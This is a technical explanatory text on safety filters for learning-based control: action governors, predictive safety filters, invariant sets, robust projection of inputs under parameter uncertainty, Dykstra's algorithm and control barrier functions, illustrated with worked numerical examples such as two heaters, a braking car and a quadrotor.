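With 1 m to go, the tray is allowed to move at up to 3.45 m/s. At that speed, it would have to slow down at about 10 m/s² to stay under the falling limit. By the paper's figures, the spring and damper can slow the heaviest tray at only about 3.5 m/s² if the unpredictable force pushes it forward, so the tray would be certain to exceed the limit even though it is still within it. The backward recursion removes such states from the safe set, so the governor reduces the magnet's pull much earlier.

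The recursion ran for 60 rounds, or 6 seconds of motion at 0.1 s per step. A nominal controller trained by reinforcement learning broke the limits when the additional force always pushed in the direction of motion, but stayed within them with the governor. Li and colleagues then ran 500 simulations with random masses and forces and found no violations.

They also let the controller keep learning with the governor in place. They used Q-learning, which estimates each input's long-term reward in each state and usually proposes the input with the highest estimate. One step works as follows.

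1. The learning controller proposes the input with the highest estimated value or, with a small probability, a random one.
2. The governor replaces the proposal if it is not admissible.
3. The system applies the resulting input, and the program records the reward and the next state.
4. The program updates the estimated value of the proposed input, using the reward that the applied input earned.

The controller therefore learns as if the governor were part of the tray. In this test, the true mass was 1.3 kg and the station was 5.5 m away, both different from the values the original controller was based on. The governed controller never broke a limit in 20 training runs. Without the governor, violations became rarer during training, but the trained controller still broke the limits occasionally.

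Solving a mixed-integer program at every step may be too slow for a small processor. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the governed controller, which cut the average computing time by over 95%. The network closely matched the original controller in their simulations, but it only approximates the governor's output and has no guarantee.

### The Generalized Action Governor

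Fang and colleagues show that the safe set does not have to be invariant. Their Generalized Action Governor uses a set of pairs (x, v), where x is the state and v is a reference, such as a target position, that a backup controller steers toward. From any pair in the set, with v held constant, the backup controller must satisfy the constraints at every later step and eventually return the system to the set. An invariant set is the special case in which the return always takes one step.

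For example, the set for a crane could contain only states in which the load hangs almost still. Moving the load makes it swing, so the state leaves the set. The set still qualifies if the swing stays within the limits and then dies down. Allowing such excursions makes the set easier to find and often simpler to store.

An admissible input must satisfy the constraints now and bring every possible next state into the set for some v. If the governor must use the backup controller while the state is in the set, it picks the v that makes the backup controller's input closest to the proposed input. If the state is outside the set, it keeps the previous v.

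To prove safety at a given time, Fang and colleagues go back to the last moment when the governor either found a correction or chose a new reference. The governor had secured a pair in the set at that moment, and the backup controller has held v constant since then, so by the definition of the set no constraint can have been broken. The proof does not use the eventual return, which matters for performance because it ensures that the governor is not stuck with an old reference forever.

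For linear systems with convex constraints, the set can consist of all pairs from which the backup controller satisfies the constraints forever. This set is invariant, and under mild conditions a finite number of inequalities describes it, so the governor needs only the one-step search. For systems with finitely many states, Fang and colleagues start with a small invariant set and repeatedly add each pair whose possible successors are all known to be safe.

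The two methods produced nearly the same sets on a system with a position and a speed. But the grid version rounds each next state to the nearest grid point, so its guarantee does not hold exactly for the continuous system. Sonmez and colleagues instead account for every cell where the next state could land.

In the same example, the position must stay below 20 and the input must lie between −6 and 6. Fang and colleagues report that the governor kept these constraints from a position of 14 and a speed of 6, but no allowed input can do this under the stated model. The position is 20 one step later, and even an input of −6 leaves a speed of 0.98 after the disturbance, so the position then rises to 20.98. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. Their learning experiment does not depend on this starting point, because it restarted from random safe states every 20 steps. The average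 cost in that experiment fell without any violations.

### Planning a way back at every step

A predictive safety filter does not need a large safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for a short plan that begins with an input close to the proposal and ends in a small set known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use such a filter for reinforcement learning. It chooses N inputs that minimise the difference between the first input and the proposal, subject to three requirements:

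- every planned input and state respects the limits,
- the plan stays where the model is accurate enough,
- the last state lies in the terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The filter applies only the first input and plans again at the next step. If the proposal allows a safe return, the filter passes it unchanged.

If the search fails, the filter searches again with a horizon of N − 1 steps. With an exact model, this second search must succeed, because the rest of the previous plan is still valid and reaches the terminal set in N − 1 steps. If full-length searches keep failing, the horizon shrinks by one step each time until the system reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

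In the car example, the terminal set could contain all states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall. Stopping from 10 m/s with the weakest brakes takes 3.1 s, or 32 steps, so a filter with a horizon of 20 steps would find no plan at that speed, even with the wall a kilometre away.

With an uncertain model, the real state drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more for later steps. At step i of the plan, they reduce the limits by the fraction

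ε(i) = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − ρ^(1/2))

Here ε is a design parameter, and ρ is a number below 1 that measures how slowly feedback can remove a deviation from the plan. With the experiment's values of ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the reduction is 2% at the first step and 38% at the twentieth. A plan of 58 steps would leave no permitted states, so lengthening the plan eventually makes the filter more restrictive.

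The paper proves that for every ε there is some model error small enough for the filter to keep the system safe with the chosen probability, but the theorem does not give a formula for this error. The paper suggests finding it by simulating sampled models and lowering the bound until every run satisfies the tightened limits. The values in the experiment were chosen with this kind of sampling, so the guarantee there is partly empirical.

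The task was to swing a simulated pendulum up from its hanging position with a weak motor. The pendulum was not allowed to pass the upright position by more than 5 degrees. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging, where the motor can switch off. The controller learned the task in eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same controller broke the limits.

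Some filters simulate a fixed backup controller instead of optimising a plan. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), two such methods, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, test a trajectory that follows the nominal controller and then the backup controller. If the simulation reaches the terminal set safely, the filter accepts the trajectory. Simulating takes less computation than optimising, but it finds only the route to the terminal set that this backup controller would take.

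A plan without a terminal set does not provide the same guarantee. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) filter a parking controller that considers four spaces at once, and acknowledge that their method does not guarantee recursive feasibility. Yet none of their 600 filtered runs ended in a collision. The car model probably explains much of this. Its speed is at most 3 m/s and reaches the commanded value in a single step, so the car can stop almost immediately, whereas a real car at 10 m/s cannot.

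The car stayed safe but did not always park, though. With a filter that stayed close to the single preferred manoeuvre, it failed to park in all 50 runs in which a wall blocked the way, usually because it stopped in front of the wall. Jun and Joa's filter can switch to another manoeuvre, and the car parked in 48 of those runs when the filter used a horizon of 10 steps and in all 50 when it used 20.

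### Offline sets, online plans and the number of states

The choice between these methods depends largely on the number of state variables. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. In every round, the backward recursion has to test each remaining cell with different inputs, disturbances and parameter values.

Sonmez and colleagues avoid most of this work for monotone systems, in which one direction along each axis is always safer. When one car follows another, for example, a larger gap, a slower following car or a faster lead car is always safer. The program therefore needs to store only the smallest safe gap for each pair of speeds, which it can find by binary search. With 1,000 points on each of three axes, this takes roughly 10 million checks per round, compared with up to a trillion for the earlier method.

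Their program computed invariant sets on three-dimensional grids of a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds, and on grids of 100 trillion cells in under two minutes. This is fast enough to recompute a safe set while the car is driving. But the method cannot handle a car that must keep its distance from vehicles both in front and behind, because a larger gap on one side means a smaller gap on the other.

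Ellipsoids need far less storage. An ellipsoid is the set of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, and for six state variables the symmetric matrix P has only 21 distinct entries. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, compute such an ellipsoid and a linear backup controller u = Kx. The ellipsoid is invariant if, at every point of its boundary, the backup controller keeps the state from moving outward under every disturbance. A single semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, finds the largest ellipsoid that is invariant, lies within the state limits and keeps the backup controller's inputs within the actuator limits.

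One example is a small quadrotor that must not tilt by more than 60 degrees. When its position controller commanded extreme manoeuvres, the filter kept the tilt below 48 degrees. With a filter based on a control barrier function, which limits how fast the state may approach the boundary, the tilt exceeded 60 degrees within 0.54 s in one test and 1.69 s in another. For most of both tests, no torque within the motors' range could satisfy the barrier-function constraint. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the barrier-function filter did not account for disturbances, but it shows what can happen when a filter's design ignores actuator limits.

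The description of the uncertainty matters as much here as in the scalar example. The quadrotor's rotation is nonlinear, and the error of a linear model grows with its angular speed. Pordal and colleagues compared an error bound that grows with angular speed against a constant bound set to the largest error. The growing bound gave an invariant ellipsoid for all 120 combinations of tilt and speed limits, and the constant bound for only 35. In those 35, the growing bound's ellipsoid typically had about 1.5 times the volume of the other, and at most 11.4 times.

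An ellipsoid can still leave out many safe states, because the true safe region usually has corners. Pordal and colleagues' filter blends the proposal with the backup input instead of projecting it onto the admissible inputs. Blending starts where xᵀPx reaches 0.1. In six dimensions, the region inside that threshold is only a thousandth of the ellipsoid's volume, although a hovering quadrotor stays near the centre.

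Predictive filters do most of their computation online. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, explains that the terminal set can be small and simple because planning enlarges the region from which the filter can certify safety. For a linear system with linear constraints, finding the plan is a quadratic program, which computers solve reliably. For a nonlinear system the problem is nonconvex, so a solver may miss a plan that exists. Jun and Joa's filter took about 80 of the 100 milliseconds available per step on a fast desktop computer. Filtering all four manoeuvres separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds on average, which exceeds that limit.

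| Method | Work before operation | Work at each step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward recursion on a grid | repeated check of all cells | look up the set, correct the input | number of states |
| Robust Action Governor | recursion with polyhedra | mixed-integer program | number of pieces and corners |
| Ellipsoidal set | one semidefinite program for each choice of tuning values | evaluate xᵀPx, blend two inputs | poor fit to the safe region |
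| Predictive safety filter | small terminal set | optimise a whole plan | solving time and horizon |
| Simulated backup controller | backup controller and terminal set | simulate a trajectory | quality of the backup controller |

A predictive filter still needs a valid terminal set. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves that its filter always has a plan, but the proof assumes a terminal controller that keeps the system in an invariant set as long as the network's uncertainty stays below a bound. For a mobile robot, the terminal set also depends on the obstacles. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a set computed offline for one environment may be invalid in another, so the robot has to compute a new one as it moves.

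## Several inputs and several constraints

With a single input, the filter clips the proposed value to an interval. With two or more inputs, the admissible inputs form a region, and the filter can move an unsafe proposal to many points on the region's edge.

Suppose two heaters warm the same room. Each kilowatt from either heater adds 1 °C by the end of the step, and without heating the room would end the step 1 °C below its upper limit, so the two powers, in kilowatts, must satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. If the nominal controller proposes 1 kW from each heater, the filter could halve both, switch one off, or set a split in between.

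### Each constraint gives a half-space

For several states and inputs, the model becomes

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where x, u and w are vectors, and A and B are matrices of parameters. A linear constraint on the next state has the form h·x(t+1) ≤ d. Substituting the model and allowing for the worst disturbance gives

(Bᵀh)·u ≤ d − h·(A x) − max(h·w)

For given A and B, the right side is a known number once the filter has measured the state. If we write g for the vector Bᵀh and c for that number, the constraint is g·u ≤ c. The inputs that satisfy it form a half-space, which is one side of a line for two inputs or of a plane for three. The vector g is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the forbidden side.

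Actuator limits are half-spaces too, and an invariant set with flat faces adds one more per face. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* also covers sets built from data, which may be given as a list of corners instead of faces. The filter then also solves for one nonnegative weight per corner and requires the next state to be a weighted average of the corners using those weights.

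The admissible set is the intersection of these half-spaces over every constraint and every parameter value in the uncertainty set. It is convex, so unless it is empty, it has exactly one point nearest to the proposed input.

### Checking the vertices of the uncertainty set

Infinitely many parameter values give infinitely many half-spaces. If the uncertainty set is a polytope (a bounded shape with flat faces), the filter only has to check the constraints at its vertices, because the constraint at any other parameter value is a weighted average of those at the vertices. The Robust Action Governor uses this check. *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2024) gives a short proof that it is sufficient for any number of vertices. The check adds no conservatism, because the vertices belong to the uncertainty set.

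The argument holds only if A and B vary linearly with the parameters. An uncertain mass, for example, appears in the equations of motion as 1/mass, so the engineer should treat 1/mass as the parameter.

The number of vertices can be a problem because it doubles with each entry of A and B that has its own range. A model with n states and m inputs has n(n + m) entries. If each has its own range, there are 256 vertices for two states and two inputs, and 16.8 million for four states and two inputs. The count is usually lower because a single physical parameter often affects several entries. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) describes its model with p such parameters, which gives 2ᵖ vertices.

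Known relations between the parameters do not always reduce the number of vertices much. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) considers uncertain probabilities, which must add up to 1. With 20 possible outcomes, and a range around equal probability for each, the set of allowed probabilities can still have at least 184,756 vertices.

For a box of independent ranges, the filter can avoid listing vertices. As in the scalar case, the sign of each uᵢ determines which end of the range of its coefficient gᵢ is the worst case. If ĝ is the midpoint of the box and eᵢ are the half-widths, the robust constraint is

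ĝ·u + e₁|u₁| + … + eₘ|uₘ| ≤ c

where c already includes the worst case of A x, which does not depend on u. Writing each uᵢ as the difference of two nonnegative numbers makes the constraint linear, so a single inequality replaces the 16.8 million.

A similar method works for any polytope, according to a survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*. Suppose the set contains every g with M g ≤ k. Then g·u ≤ c holds for the whole set exactly when some vector p with no negative entries satisfies Mᵀp = u and k·p ≤ c. It is easy to see that such a p is sufficient, because

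g·u = (M g)·p ≤ k·p ≤ c

The filter adds p to its unknowns, and the size of the problem grows with the number of faces instead of the number of vertices.

### Coefficients in a ball

Confidence regions from least squares are naturally ellipsoids, which have no vertices. The simplest ellipsoid is a ball, in which g = ĝ + δ and the error δ has length at most ρ. The constraint is then

ĝ·u + δ·u ≤ c, for every such δ

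The term δ·u is largest when δ points in the same direction as u and has its full length ρ, which makes it ρ‖u‖. Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constraint therefore holds for the whole ball exactly when

ĝ·u + ρ‖u‖ ≤ c

If c is negative, the filter has to push the state back, and an input that does this exists only if ρ is smaller than ‖ĝ‖. Otherwise the ball contains g = 0, so the inputs might have no effect. This condition on ρ is the counterpart of requiring b to have a known sign.

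The shape of the uncertainty set determines which optimisation problem the filter solves. Minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities is a quadratic program. The term ρ‖u‖ gives the admissible set a curved boundary, which makes the problem a second-order cone program. Both are convex, but a second-order cone program usually takes longer to solve.

| Uncertainty set for g | Robust constraint | Program |
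|---|---|---|
| box with half-widths eᵢ | ĝ·u + Σ eᵢ\|uᵢ\| ≤ c | quadratic |
| errors whose absolute values add up to at most ρ | ĝ·u + ρ max\|uᵢ\| ≤ c | quadratic |
| polytope M g ≤ k | k·p ≤ c, Mᵀp = u, p ≥ 0 | quadratic |
| ball of radius ρ | ĝ·u + ρ‖u‖ ≤ c | second-order cone |
| ellipsoid ĝ + E z with ‖z‖ ≤ ρ | ĝ·u + ρ‖Eᵀu‖ ≤ c | second-order cone |

Standard solvers for second-order cone programs take a linear objective. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) shows how to convert the squared distance into a linear objective by adding one variable and one cone constraint.

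The cone constraint is necessary only if the uncertainty depends on the input. In *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (2023), the error of a learned model grows with the input, so the filter must solve a second-order cone program. The filter in *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots* (2024) also solves one in general, but this reduces to a quadratic program when the uncertainty term does not involve the input. Farokhi and colleagues avoid the dependence by using the largest input the actuators allow, whatever input the filter chooses. This keeps the constraints linear but makes them tighter than necessary.

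A ball can also be less conservative than a box if there are many uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a result for independent errors that are symmetric around zero and never exceed e in size. If a linear constraint holds for every error vector of length up to Ωe, the true coefficients satisfy it with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω²/2). For 95%, Ω is 2.45. With 20 coefficients multiplying numbers of equal size, this ball tightens the constraint 55% as much as the box does. With five or fewer coefficients, the ball contains the whole box, so it has no benefit. A filter's parameters stay the same from step to step, though, so if the true values are in the remaining 5%, the constraint may fail repeatedly.

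These results cover linear constraints. If the safe set is an ellipsoid, the constraint on the next state is quadratic. Checking every vertex of a parameter polytope still works, but Bertsimas and colleagues report that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids the exponential growth in every case.

### Projection onto one half-space

When only one linear constraint matters, the nearest admissible input has a simple formula. If the proposal v satisfies g·v ≤ c, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it applies

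u = v − ((g·v − c)/‖g‖²) g

The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the correction points along −g. The fraction gives the distance needed to make g·u equal c.

In the heater example, g = (1, 1), c = 1 and the proposed input is v = (1, 1). The proposal exceeds the limit by 1 and ‖g‖² is 2, so the filter subtracts 0.5 from each input and applies (0.5, 0.5). This correction has length 0.71. Switching off only the first heater gives (0, 1), which also meets the limit but requires a correction of length 1.

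Now suppose that g is known only to lie within 0.2 of (1, 1). The proposal and the constraint treat the two heaters identically, so the nearest input has the form (s, s), and

2s + 0.2 × √2 s = 1

This gives s = 0.438. If g instead lies in a box with each coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2, the worst case for positive powers is (1.2, 1.2), which gives s = 0.417. The box is more restrictive because it contains the ball.

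A fixed tightening restricts the inputs more when the actuator limits are larger. If each heater can deliver up to 1 kW, ‖u‖ is at most 1.41, so replacing 0.2‖u‖ with its largest value gives u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.717 and an input of (0.359, 0.359). With 3 kW heaters, the same method would allow only 0.076 kW from each, although the filter never needs an input near 3 kW.

### Correcting one constraint at a time

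With several constraints, applying the half-space formula to each in turn can miss the nearest admissible input. Suppose the second heater also has a limit of 0.7 kW. Starting from (1, 1), enforcing this limit first gives (1, 0.7), and enforcing the limit on the total then gives (0.65, 0.35). Both limits now hold, so the filter stops. But the correction has length 0.74, and the nearest admissible input is still (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71. Enforcing the limit on the total first would have given this input in one step. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example.

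A later correction can also undo an earlier one. Suppose the second heater has a minimum of 0.6 kW instead of the 0.7 kW limit, perhaps to keep its pipes from freezing. The proposal (1, 1) satisfies this minimum. Enforcing the limit on the total gives (0.5, 0.5), which violates the minimum, and raising the second input to 0.6 brings the total back above its limit, to 1.1. Further rounds approach the nearest admissible input, (0.4, 0.6), and each round halves the remaining error, but a filter that stops after a finite number of rounds still violates one of the constraints slightly.

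Ouyang (2020), in *Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes*, shows that whether successive correction succeeds for two constraints depends on the sign of g₁·g₂.

- If g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular or parallel, and the two half-spaces overlap, one pass gives the nearest point. Clipping each input separately to its actuator range is therefore an exact projection.
- If g₁·g₂ is positive, one pass satisfies both constraints but may miss the nearest point. This can happen only if the proposal violates both constraints and still violates the second after the first correction.
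- If g₁·g₂ is negative, repeated passes converge to the nearest point. Each pass reduces the error at least by the factor |g₁·g₂|/(‖g₁‖‖g₂‖), which is close to 1 if the boundaries are nearly parallel and face each other.

Dykstra's algorithm finds the point nearest to the proposal in the overlap of any number of convex sets. It stores the last correction made for each constraint and adds it back before correcting for that constraint again. In the example with the 0.7 kW limit, the first round ends at (0.65, 0.35) as before. The algorithm then adds back the 0.3 kW it had removed from the second heater, which gives (0.65, 0.65). This meets the 0.7 kW limit without a new correction. Next it adds back the 0.35 kW it had removed from each heater to meet the limit on the total, which restores the original proposal. Correcting for the total again gives (0.5, 0.5). *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*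 (2026) explains that if the stored corrections converge, they add up to the difference between the proposal and the final point, and each is perpendicular to the boundary of its constraint. This is the condition for a nearest point.

The algorithm can be slow, and Bauschke and colleagues prove that it can stay at the same wrong point for an arbitrarily long time. Suppose two motors, each limited to outputs between −1 and 1, must produce a total of exactly 1, and a badly trained controller proposes (−50, 51). By their formula, if the algorithm enforces the total first in each round, it ends each of the first 99 rounds at (−1, 1), whose total is 0, before it starts moving toward the correct answer, (0, 1). A program that stops when the result no longer changes would apply the wrong input.

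### Projection without an optimiser

General-purpose solvers can handle these quadratic programs, but they are hard to certify for aircraft and too slow to call at every step of large reinforcement-learning runs. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) gives conditions under which a direct calculation produces the same answer as the solver.

The calculation starts with the constraints that the proposal violates and finds the smallest correction that makes all of them hold with equality. If G is the matrix whose rows are the vectors g of those constraints, and r lists the amounts by which the proposal exceeds their limits, then

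λ = (G Gᵀ)⁻¹ r

u = v − Gᵀλ

The formula requires the rows of G to be linearly independent. Each entry of λ, called a multiplier, measures how far the correction moves away from one boundary. Goel proves that u is the exact projection if and only if no entry of λ is negative and u satisfies all the constraints, including those the proposal already satisfied.

The heaters show both ways to fail. With the 0.7 kW limit, the proposal exceeds the second heater's limit by 0.3 kW and the limit on the total by 1 kW. The multipliers for these limits are −0.4 and 0.7, and the result is (0.3, 0.7). This input is safe, but the correction, which has length 0.76, is larger than necessary. The negative multiplier means that the calculation raised the second heater to its limit when it could have stayed below it. With the 0.6 kW minimum, the proposal violates only the limit on the total. The calculation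 returns (0.5, 0.5), which is below the minimum, so it fails the first condition.

Goel shows that the result is exact if all the vectors g are perpendicular to each other. It is also exact if the proposal violates only one constraint and that constraint's g has a nonnegative dot product with every other g.

If the test fails, the program can try other combinations of constraints with the same formula until one passes. With m inputs, it never has to combine more than m constraints. Two inputs and ten constraints give 56 combinations, including the empty one, but six inputs and 20 constraints give 60,460. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) covers only two inputs and two constraints, so it writes out all four cases.

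Goel simulated a vehicle steering past two round obstacles. For part of the run, the direct result was safe but had a negative multiplier, so the program had to search. A filter call took 17 microseconds on average, compared with 658 for a standard solver, and the two methods gave the same inputs to within 0.0000001. The filter's slowest call was only about five times faster than the solver's slowest, and for a controller with a fixed deadline, the slowest call matters more than the average.

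Parameter uncertainty makes the direct calculation less useful. If each coefficient of g lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the proposal (1, 1) violates the constraint at all four vertices. This gives four vectors in a plane, where at most two can be linearly independent, so the formula does not apply. The engineer can avoid this problem by first identifying the worst vertex, which is easy here because the heaters cannot deliver negative power. The method does not work for a ball of coefficients, because the ball's boundary is curved.

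Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, search less often by reusing the combination of constraints that determined the last input. The state changes little between steps, so the same constraints usually determine the next input too. The program checks that combination first and searches only if it fails. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, it searched at 8 of 3,000 steps. In tests on random problems, trying every combination was faster than a solver when there were many inputs and few constraints, and slower in the opposite case.

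For a linear system with linear constraints and a linear nominal controller, each combination of constraints gives one linear formula for the input. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) uses this to describe the filtered system as a set of linear pieces that join continuously. In the scalar case, the truncated linear controllers have three such pieces, one in the middle and one at each limit.

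### Choosing the distance

With one input, every reasonable measure of distance selects the same admissible input, but with several, the correction depends on the measure and even on the units. If the program records the first heater's power in hundreds of watts and the second's in kilowatts, a change of 1 kW counts as 10 for the first heater and 1 for the second. The nearest admissible input to (1, 1) kW is then about 0.99 kW for the first heater and 0.01 kW for the second, instead of 0.5 kW each.

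An engineer can set the weights deliberately, as in the Robust Action Governor, by minimising (u − v)ᵀR(u − v) for a positive-definite matrix R. The projection onto a half-space then becomes

u = v − ((g·v − c)/(gᵀR⁻¹g)) R⁻¹g

For example, if changes to the first heater count four times as much as changes to the second, the filter applies (0.8, 0.2). If the filter instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it has no single answer, because that sum is 1 kW for (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and every input between them.

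A suitable R can also make the calculation easier. The filter can measure changes in the two limited quantities, the total and the second heater's power, instead of changes in the two inputs. Each limit then restricts one quantity, so the filter can clip the two separately. With the 0.7 kW limit, this gives a total of 1 kW and 0.7 kW for the second heater, so the input is (0.3, 0.7). This input fails Goel's test, but it is the nearest input within both limits under this distance. Mestres and colleagues note that their general formula agrees with an earlier one for limits on a system's outputs when R has the form the earlier work requires.

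Weights can also represent performance. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) computes them from the second derivatives of the action-value function, the long-term reward that Q-learning estimates. Changes that would reduce the reward sharply get larger weights, so the filter corrects mostly in directions that reduce it less. An error in the estimated reward can make a correction sacrifice more reward than necessary, but it can't make the correction unsafe, because the filter still chooses only from the admissible set.

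## Continuous time and control barrier functions

The filters described so far predict the state at the next time step and check it against the limits. Many filters for robots and vehicles instead use continuous time, where the model gives the state's rate of change and there is no next state to check. A control barrier function turns a limit on the state into a limit on that rate.

A barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter admits an input only if

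dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all, so the state cannot cross. With the usual choice α(h) = k h, h never falls below h(0)e^(−kt).

The function h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an allowed input that meets this condition. The safety theorem in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* also requires that the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary and that the filtered input is continuous in the state. Computing the input is easy given a valid h, but there is no general method for finding one.

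For the car approaching a wall, the distance h to the wall does not qualify as a barrier function. The brakes change the speed, so no input can immediately stop the distance from falling. A standard remedy is to use dh/dt + k₁h as a new barrier function, which limits the speed to k₁ times the distance. Following this limit requires a deceleration of k₁ times the speed. With brakes that may provide only 3.2 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs k₁ ≤ 0.32 and may come no closer than 31 m at that speed. The stopping-distance formula allowed 15.6 m, so a valid barrier function can keep the car twice as far from the wall as necessary.

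### The scalar filter

Let the system be dx/dt = a x + b u, with x required to stay below D. (Here a is a growth rate per second instead of a multiplier per step.) With h = D − x, the rate dh/dt is −(a x + b u), and the condition becomes

a x + b u ≤ k(D − x)

For b above zero, this gives

u ≤ (k(D − x) − a x)/b

The filter again clips the input. For D = 2, k = 1 and x = 1.5, the limit is 0.5 − 1.65 = −1.15 if a = 1.1 and b = 1.

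If a lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and b between 0.8 and 1.2, the worst case follows the same rule as in discrete time. The highest a makes the numerator 0.5 − 1.95 = −1.45. Because this is negative, the filter divides by the lowest b, which gives a robust limit of −1.81. A nominal controller u = −0.6x outputs −0.9, which the filter lowers to −1.81.

A lower limit of −2 on the state adds a second barrier function, x + 2. By the same calculation the input must be at least −4.04, so the admissible interval runs from −4.04 to −1.81.

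### Early or late intervention

The constant k sets how fast the state may approach the limit. When the filter is active and the parameters are exact, the distance to the limit shrinks as e^(−kt). The table gives the state above which the filter starts to change the proposal −0.6x, and how much an error of 0.01 in the measured state changes the robust limit at that point.

| k | Intervenes above, exact parameters | Intervenes above, uncertain parameters | Change in the limit |
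|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 0.27 |

A small k makes the filter intervene while the state is still far from the limit. With a large k, the filter leaves the nominal input unchanged for longer but then corrects hard, amplifies sensor noise, and has less margin for the delay between a computer's input updates. The input needed at the limit, x = 2, does not depend on k. It is −2.2 with exact parameters and −3.25 in the worst case.

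With limits on both sides, k can also be too small. At x = 2 and k = 0.5, the upper limit requires an input of at most −3.25. The lower limit is four units away, but it still restricts how fast the state may fall, so it requires an input of at least −3.17. No input meets both requirements, and in this example k must be at least 0.525.

### Taking the worst case

The first way to handle unknown parameters is to require the condition for all their possible values. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022) call h a robust control barrier function if every safe state has an allowed input that keeps dh/dt at or above −α(h) for every parameter value in the uncertainty set. Their model is linear in the unknown parameters, which include the strength of each input's effect.

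Finding the smallest dh/dt is a linear program over the parameters. Cohen and colleagues replace this program with its dual, as in the previous section for a polytope of coefficients. The filter then solves one quadratic program for the input and one multiplier for each face of the uncertainty set.

In the scalar example at the robust limit, the multiplier for the face a = 1.3 has size 1.5, equal to the state, and the multiplier for b = 0.8 has size 1.81, equal to the size of the input. The other two multipliers are zero, so the optimisation has identified a = 1.3, b = 0.8 as the worst corner without listing all the corners. The worst-case dh/dt is therefore −1.3 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.81 = −0.5, the lowest value the condition allows.

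This method needs only a range for b. The range may formally include zero, but the theorem assumes that every safe state has an admissible input. In the example, this assumption holds near the limit only if b_lo is above zero.

### Adapting the estimate

A filter can instead use a single estimate, adjust it during operation and keep a margin for its error. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, introduced this approach for systems whose response to the input is known exactly. In the scalar example, b is then known and only a is uncertain. The filter replaces a with an estimate â and requires

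â x + b u ≤ 0

The term k(D − x) is missing, so no input is allowed that would, according to the estimate, move the state toward the limit. The program updates the estimate by dâ/dt = γx, where γ is the adaptation gain.

The proof follows the quantity

H = D − x − (a − â)²/(2γ)

The derivative of H is −(â x + b u) plus two terms that contain the unknown error a − â. The update rule makes those two terms cancel, so H cannot fall. If H starts at zero or above, the state stays below D. This starting condition requires a gain γ ≥ c²/(2h), where c bounds the initial error and h is the initial distance from D. For c = 0.2, the gain must be at least 0.04 when starting from x = 1.5 and at least 2 from x = 1.99.

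This rule raises â as long as x is positive, even if the measurements show that a is small, so it does not fit the estimate to data. Adaptation makes the filter more cautious until the state is certainly safe.

Taylor and Ames show that restoring the term k(D − x) can break the guarantee. For dx/dt = θ + u with limits of ±1, they construct a controller that meets the relaxed condition, yet the state and the estimation error settle into a cycle that leaves the limits. This can happen because the proof protects H, which the filter cannot compute without knowing the error. They instead propose a barrier function that is constant except near the limit, so the filter acts only there. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows that this can make the input jump rapidly between zero and the estimate.

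Lopez and colleagues restore the missing term safely by subtracting the largest value that the error term in H can have:

â x + b u ≤ k(D − x − m), with m = (a_hi − a_lo)²/(2γ)

For γ = 1 and the range from 0.9 to 1.3, m is 0.08, so the state may approach 1.92. Faster adaptation shrinks the margin, but Lopez and colleagues warn that high gains have well-known side effects. They also assume that the response to the input is known.

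With b = 1 and â = 1.1, the largest input the adaptive filter allows at x = 1.5 is −1.23, slightly stricter than the −1.15 it would allow if the parameters were known exactly. But â rises by about 1.5 per second at this state and reaches the top of its range in 0.13 seconds, which lowers the limit to −1.53. A robust filter that takes the worst case over a, with b known, would set the limit at −1.45, so the adaptive filter ends up stricter in this example.

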